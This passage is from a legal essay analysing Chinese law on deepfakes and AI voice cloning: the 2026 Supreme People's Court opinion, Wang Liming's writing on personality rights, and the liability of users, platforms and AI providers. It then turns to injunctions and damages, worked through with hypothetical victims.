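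The rule on voices does not require use or publication. It applies when someone uses a person's voice as training material without consent and imitates its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style to generate a synthetic voice that can be identified as that person's. The same three features appear in the Yin case. The overlap is probably deliberate, since the drafters went through the rules in the courts' official case database, according to the People's Court Daily (2026) in *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*.

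The Supreme People's Court left the disagreement between the Beijing and Chengdu courts unsettled, because Article 4 doesn't say who has to be able to identify the voice. If only advertisers recognise an actor's voice, the actor can cite Yin and the company can still cite the Chengdu decision.

The reference to training material may make proof harder. The "Meng Shuai" actor would have to show that his recordings went into the model, but he couldn't find out whether they had. One rule in the opinion could help him, because it requires a developer who denies infringement to produce evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model, since outsiders can't get this information. But Li Jian, who heads one of the court's civil divisions, presented it as a rule for copyright disputes, as Liu Yan (2026) reports for China Youth Daily in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. His reason applies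 just as well to voices, and a judge could borrow the rule, but Article 4 doesn't require it.

Some tools can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio without retraining the model, so a defendant might argue that the clip isn't "training material". A court should give this argument little weight, since Article 1023 protects the voice without mentioning training.

The last part of Article 4 lets a dead person's close relatives sue anyone who makes or uses a digital version of that person without authority and infringes the person's name, portrait or reputation. The drafters added this at the request of the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body.

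### How this compares with Wang's reading

The published accounts of these cases cite neither Wang nor any other scholar, and he is not known to have commented on the Yin judgment. The Supreme People's Court thanked experts and scholars for their help with the opinion but did not name them. So where the courts agree with Wang, that is not evidence that they followed him.

The courts agree with Wang on a good deal. His 2020 paper treats face swapping as an infringement without requiring profit or ridicule, and so does Article 4. His concern about the source material used to make a deepfake fits the template case, where only the data claim succeeded. In 2018 he warned about products that imitate a person and hold a conversation, which fairly describes the AI companion.

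The courts have used the ban on forgery much less than one would expect from Wang's account. Peng won because he hadn't consented, which would have been enough without the Code's words about information technology. In the template case, the ban didn't apply even though the company really had used AI to alter a face. The consent rule is easier to use because an identifiable claimant doesn't also have to show that the picture is a forgery.

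The courts have not committed to Wang's view that the voice is a personality interest. The holding in Yin and Article 4 both use the term 声音权益, "voice rights and interests", which could cover either a right or an interest. The Beijing Internet Court's comment on Yin even uses the term "voice right" (声音权). The choice of words did not disadvantage Yin, because she won without having to prove malice.

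Wang's list of possible infringements is broader than Article 4 because it includes illegal imitation of a voice by any means. The shop that hires a host who sounds like the actress hasn't trained a model or generated a synthetic voice, so Article 4 doesn't apply. The actress would have to rely on Article 1023 itself, and the shop would no doubt cite the Chengdu court on tolerating similar voices.

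## Who is liable for a deepfake, and what can the victim obtain?

The actress knows that the shop is responsible, but many victims have several possible defendants. Suppose a man uses a face-swapping app to put his former partner, a primary school teacher, into a pornographic clip. He sends it to a chat group of her pupils' parents, and somebody copies it to a video site. She could sue the man, the app company or the site, but the law treats them differently.

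Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, anyone who harms another person's civil rights or interests through fault is liable. Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion has judges apply this general rule to AI unless a statute presumes fault or makes it irrelevant. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault, so the teacher may find it easier to bring a claim against a company over her facial data than over her portrait.

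Fault matters mainly for damages. Wang (2019) writes in *论侵害人格权的诉前禁令制度* that people can assert their personality rights whether or not the other side was at fault or caused any harm. That fits the Yin case, in which the app company was not at fault and did not have to pay, but still had to apologise.

### The maker and the platform

The man is the easiest defendant to hold liable. Article 1194 makes internet users and service providers liable for infringements they commit online, and he acted deliberately. Using AI software doesn't excuse him. Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, discusses the case of the altered profile photo in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*. The Beijing Internet Court treated the AI there as a tool and the pictures as the user's own decision. Article 7 of the 2026 opinion likewise makes users liable if they maliciously prompt an AI service into producing infringing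 content that harms someone.

The Code partly protects the video site, which didn't make the clip, through a notice-and-removal rule. Under Article 1195, the teacher sends the site a notice with preliminary evidence of the infringement and her real identity. The site must forward the notice to the uploader and take necessary measures, such as deleting the clip. If it fails to act in time, it is jointly liable with the uploader for the additional harm. If 300 people watched the clip before the site should have removed it and 40,000 watched it afterwards, the site is liable only for the harm from the later viewings.

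Article 1196 lets the uploader reply that there was no infringement. The site must then lift its measures against the deepfake unless the victim complains to the authorities or sues within a reasonable time. Few people who post pornographic deepfakes will want to reply, because the reply must include their real identity.

The site loses this protection if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing. Article 1197 then makes it jointly liable even if the teacher never sent a notice. She would have a good case if the site's editors had put the clip on the front page under her name and the word "deepfake".

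### The firm that supplied the tool

The app company's liability is harder to decide because its software created the clip, but only on the man's instructions. Article 7 of the opinion largely treats such companies like platforms. If a user maliciously induced the infringing output, the company becomes liable when it receives a notice and doesn't promptly stop generating the content or block the relevant prompts. A similar rule applies if the AI produced the content without such inducement. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters thought infringement by generative AI was similar enough to ordinary online infringement to justify borrowing the notice rule.

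Cheng Xiao had argued against this approach six months earlier. A platform transmits or stores what other people have made, whereas an AI provider chooses the data, algorithms and model that determine the output. Chinese regulations on synthetic media also require providers to review user inputs and the resulting outputs. Cheng therefore regards the output as the provider's own act, so a provider at fault is liable even if it received no notice. Cheng is writing about reputation, but the argument applies equally well to faces.

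Xu Wei's *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025) cites a 2023 article by Wang as favouring fault-based liability for generative AI. Fault-based liability is compatible with either approach, because a court could find fault in how a company designed its app or only in how it responded to a notice.

Cheng's approach suits deepfakes better. The teacher will probably learn of the clip only after the man has saved and shared it, when a notice to the app company can only prevent further clips. She may also never find out which app he used. The company knows whether its app lets people put any face into pornography, even if it can't easily tell whether an uploaded photo shows the user or his former partner. If the app allows this, a judge could reasonably find the company negligent even without a prior complaint.

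The Supreme People's Court has left courts a way to reach the same result. Its adjudication committee said courts might apply Article 1197 to AI companies that ignore obvious infringements, and one account of its discussion includes the remark that companies cannot simply profit without taking responsibility. But the opinion has no separate provision on this, and an app company will no doubt cite the heading of Article 7, which directs judges to be "prudent" in finding providers liable.

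Neither approach should protect a company that supplies the victim's face itself, as the operator in Peng's case did.

### The business that profits

The face-cream shop is in a similar position if it commissioned the fake actress for its livestream. It can't use the notice rule as a defence, because it used the real actress's face and voice itself. If it bought a finished advertisement from an agency, it might argue that it reasonably believed the agency had her permission, as the app company did in the Yin case. That argument would be difficult to make about a famous actress, because her endorsement is expensive and a careful buyer would ask to see her contract.

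Courts can also award the shop's customers punitive damages if it committed fraud by using an AI imitation of a celebrity to sell goods (People's Court Daily, 2026, *以人为本智能向善*). The actress receives none of this money, but the risk of paying it may discourage shops from copying her.

### Stopping the fake before judgment

The teacher most urgently needs to stop the clip from spreading. Article 997 lets her ask a court for a personality rights injunction, an order to stop a current or imminent infringement before it causes harm that is hard to repair.

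Wang's 2019 article explains the version in the 2018 draft Code, under which people could apply before suing. According to Wang, an applicant must meet four conditions:

1. Someone is infringing her personality rights or is about to.
2. Without a prompt order, the harm will spread quickly or be hard to repair.
3. She has a good chance of winning at trial.
4. She has evidence for all this, though it can fall short of the "high degree of probability" that a trial requires.

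The victim does not have to prove that the other person has already committed a tort (a civil wrong). Wang gives the example of someone who has private photos of a celebrity and threatens to publish them. Taking the photos may have been lawful and nobody has suffered harm yet, so the celebrity would struggle to prove a tort. If she had to wait until she could prove one, the photos would already be public. The judge therefore only estimates whether she would win.

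Wang wrote that an applicant under Article 997 need not show that the conduct is unlawful, but the legislature put the word "unlawful" (违法) into the final text. This stricter wording matters little for deepfakes, because the man already broke Article 1019 when he made the clip.

The second condition is harder for the actress to meet. Wang writes that courts should not normally grant an injunction for mere unauthorized commercial use of a portrait, since money can compensate for the loss. He contrasts this with an online advertisement that uses a nude picture of someone. The teacher's case clearly resembles the nude picture, while the actress's looks more like ordinary commercial use. But Wang would also relax the condition where harm spreads quickly online, and the actress could argue that thousands of viewers now associate her with a bad face cream.

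Wang disagreed with some scholars who thought a separate injunction was unnecessary because a court can also order a defendant to stop after a trial. The order made after trial is final and is a form of tort liability, so the court must first find an infringement. An injunction comes earlier, lasts for a limited time, and doesn't decide whether anyone is liable. Wang sees the injunction as part of the personality right itself rather than as a penalty for violating one.

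Wang illustrates the value of acting early with a 2013 case in which an auction house planned to sell private letters connected with the writer Qian Zhongshu. A Beijing court stopped the sale 18 days before the auction, at the request of Qian's widow, Yang Jiang. But she had to rely on copyright, because the law did not yet provide injunctions to protect personality rights.

Such orders can also silence people who have done nothing wrong. Wang wants judges to weigh the harm to both sides and to the public, particularly when the order would stop a news report. He would let the respondent ask for a review within five days, and would make an applicant who turns out to be wrong pay for the losses she caused. These safeguards would matter a lot to someone who made a satirical deepfake of an official.

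Article 8 of the 2026 opinion adapts the injunction to AI. Si Yanli, an official at the Supreme People's Court, gave the example of a victim whose face someone had swapped into sexual material to spread rumours. Liu Yan reports that Si said courts could order the user to stop and could also order internet platforms and AI providers to take necessary measures. Article 997 mentions only the person who commits the act. Wang had already suggested in 2019 that a court could order a website to delete or block defamatory posts. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), stressed that such measures must not go further than necessary.

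Si's example was hypothetical, and published accounts of the Chinese deepfake cases describe judgments, not injunctions. It is therefore unclear whether any court has granted an injunction against a deepfake.

### Weighing the factors

At trial, the judge applies Article 998, which covers every personality right except life, body and health. It requires the judge to consider both parties' occupations, the reach of the act, the degree of fault, and the act's purpose, manner and consequences. Wang (2020), in *民法典人格权编中动态系统论的采纳与运用*, calls this the dynamic system theory. Under Wang's approach, the factors can be present to different degrees and the judge looks at how they interact, whereas under a traditional test a claim fails if one required element is missing.

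The factors might work as follows in the teacher's case:

| Factor | The teacher's case |
|---|---|
| Occupations | She depends on parents' trust; he isn't a journalist or satirist |
| Reach | First a few dozen parents, later the public |
| Fault | He did it deliberately |
| Purpose | Revenge |
| Manner | Realistic sexual images with no sign that they are fake |
| Consequences | Distress, and perhaps the loss of her job |

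Almost every factor favours the teacher. Only the small size of the chat group might help the man, but those few dozen parents are the people whose opinion matters most to her.

Wang also thinks the order in which Article 998 lists the factors determines their weight. If judges applied this strictly, occupation would matter most and consequences least, which is hard to accept. A deepfake that ruins a plumber's life isn't less serious because plumbers depend less on their reputation than teachers do. Letting the factors interact, as Wang recommends, avoids the worst of this problem, but then the order matters less.

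Wang would use the factors to decide whether someone is liable at all, not just how much they owe. The fan who made the harmless birthday clip could therefore escape liability altogether.

### Apologies and money

Article 995 exempts several claims from time limits, including claims to stop an infringement, restore a reputation and obtain an apology. If the teacher waits five years after finding the clip, she can still demand its removal and an apology, but the ordinary three-year limit may defeat her claim for damages. Under Article 1000, an apology must be proportionate to the conduct and its reach. The man would probably have to apologise in the parents' group, though she may not want to remind the parents of the clip.

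For financial loss, Article 1182 lets the victim claim either what she lost or what the infringer gained. If neither figure is clear and the parties can't agree, the court sets a sum. The actress could use her usual endorsement fee to show what she lost or what the shop saved. The teacher has no such fee, and the man earned nothing, so her financial claim may cover little more than the cost of gathering evidence and any lost wages. Courts awarded Yin 250,000 yuan and Peng 3,000 yuan, which suggests that the size of an award can depend heavily on whether the victim already sells their voice or image.

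The teacher's main claim for money would be under Article 1183, which provides damages for serious mental distress. Judges setting the amount consider the infringer's fault, the circumstances, the consequences and any profit, as well as the infringer's ability to pay and local living standards. If the man has little money, she may receive less for the same distress.

### How much should an AI provider owe?

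A victim will often prefer to sue the AI provider because it has more money. Xu Wei applies the factors in Article 998 and finds that most favour the provider, because the state encourages the AI industry, the provider didn't intend to harm anyone, and usually only the user who entered the prompt sees the output. Xu concludes that damages should usually be modest and that providers should seldom pay for mental distress. The main exception is a provider that receives a proper notice and does nothing.

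Xu also thinks providers should not have to apologise, because apologies are mainly for deliberate wrongs. Sending a correction to the users who saw the false content would be more useful.

This approach is sensible for a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone, but it fits deepfakes less well because people often make them to show to others. Xu replies that the person who spreads the clip is liable for the harm from spreading it. But the teacher then depends for compensation on a man who may be unable to pay, even if the app company could easily have blocked pornographic face swaps. The app company's apology in the Yin case is also hard to reconcile with Xu's view.

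Wang puts much more emphasis than Xu on preventing harm and on personal dignity. In his 2019 article, he argues that money cannot fully repair most injuries to personality rights, so the law should act before they happen. But the two disagree less than this suggests, because Xu accepts that victims mainly want to stop the AI from producing the same content again. Xu thinks damages are bad at achieving this because each victim can prove only a small loss, and therefore wants regulators to penalise providers as well. Xu also favours a fixed range of damages for people who can't prove their loss, although the legislature rejected a similar proposal for personal information.

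An injunction against the app company could give the teacher some of the protection that Xu thinks damages cannot provide. But Xu points out that even a provider that takes every reasonable measure may be unable to guarantee that its model will never produce the content again. A judge could order the company to block her photographs and name, or to stop offering pornographic face swaps altogether. The broader order would protect her better, since the man could easily use a new photograph and leave out her name, but the company would probably argue that the order went further than necessary.
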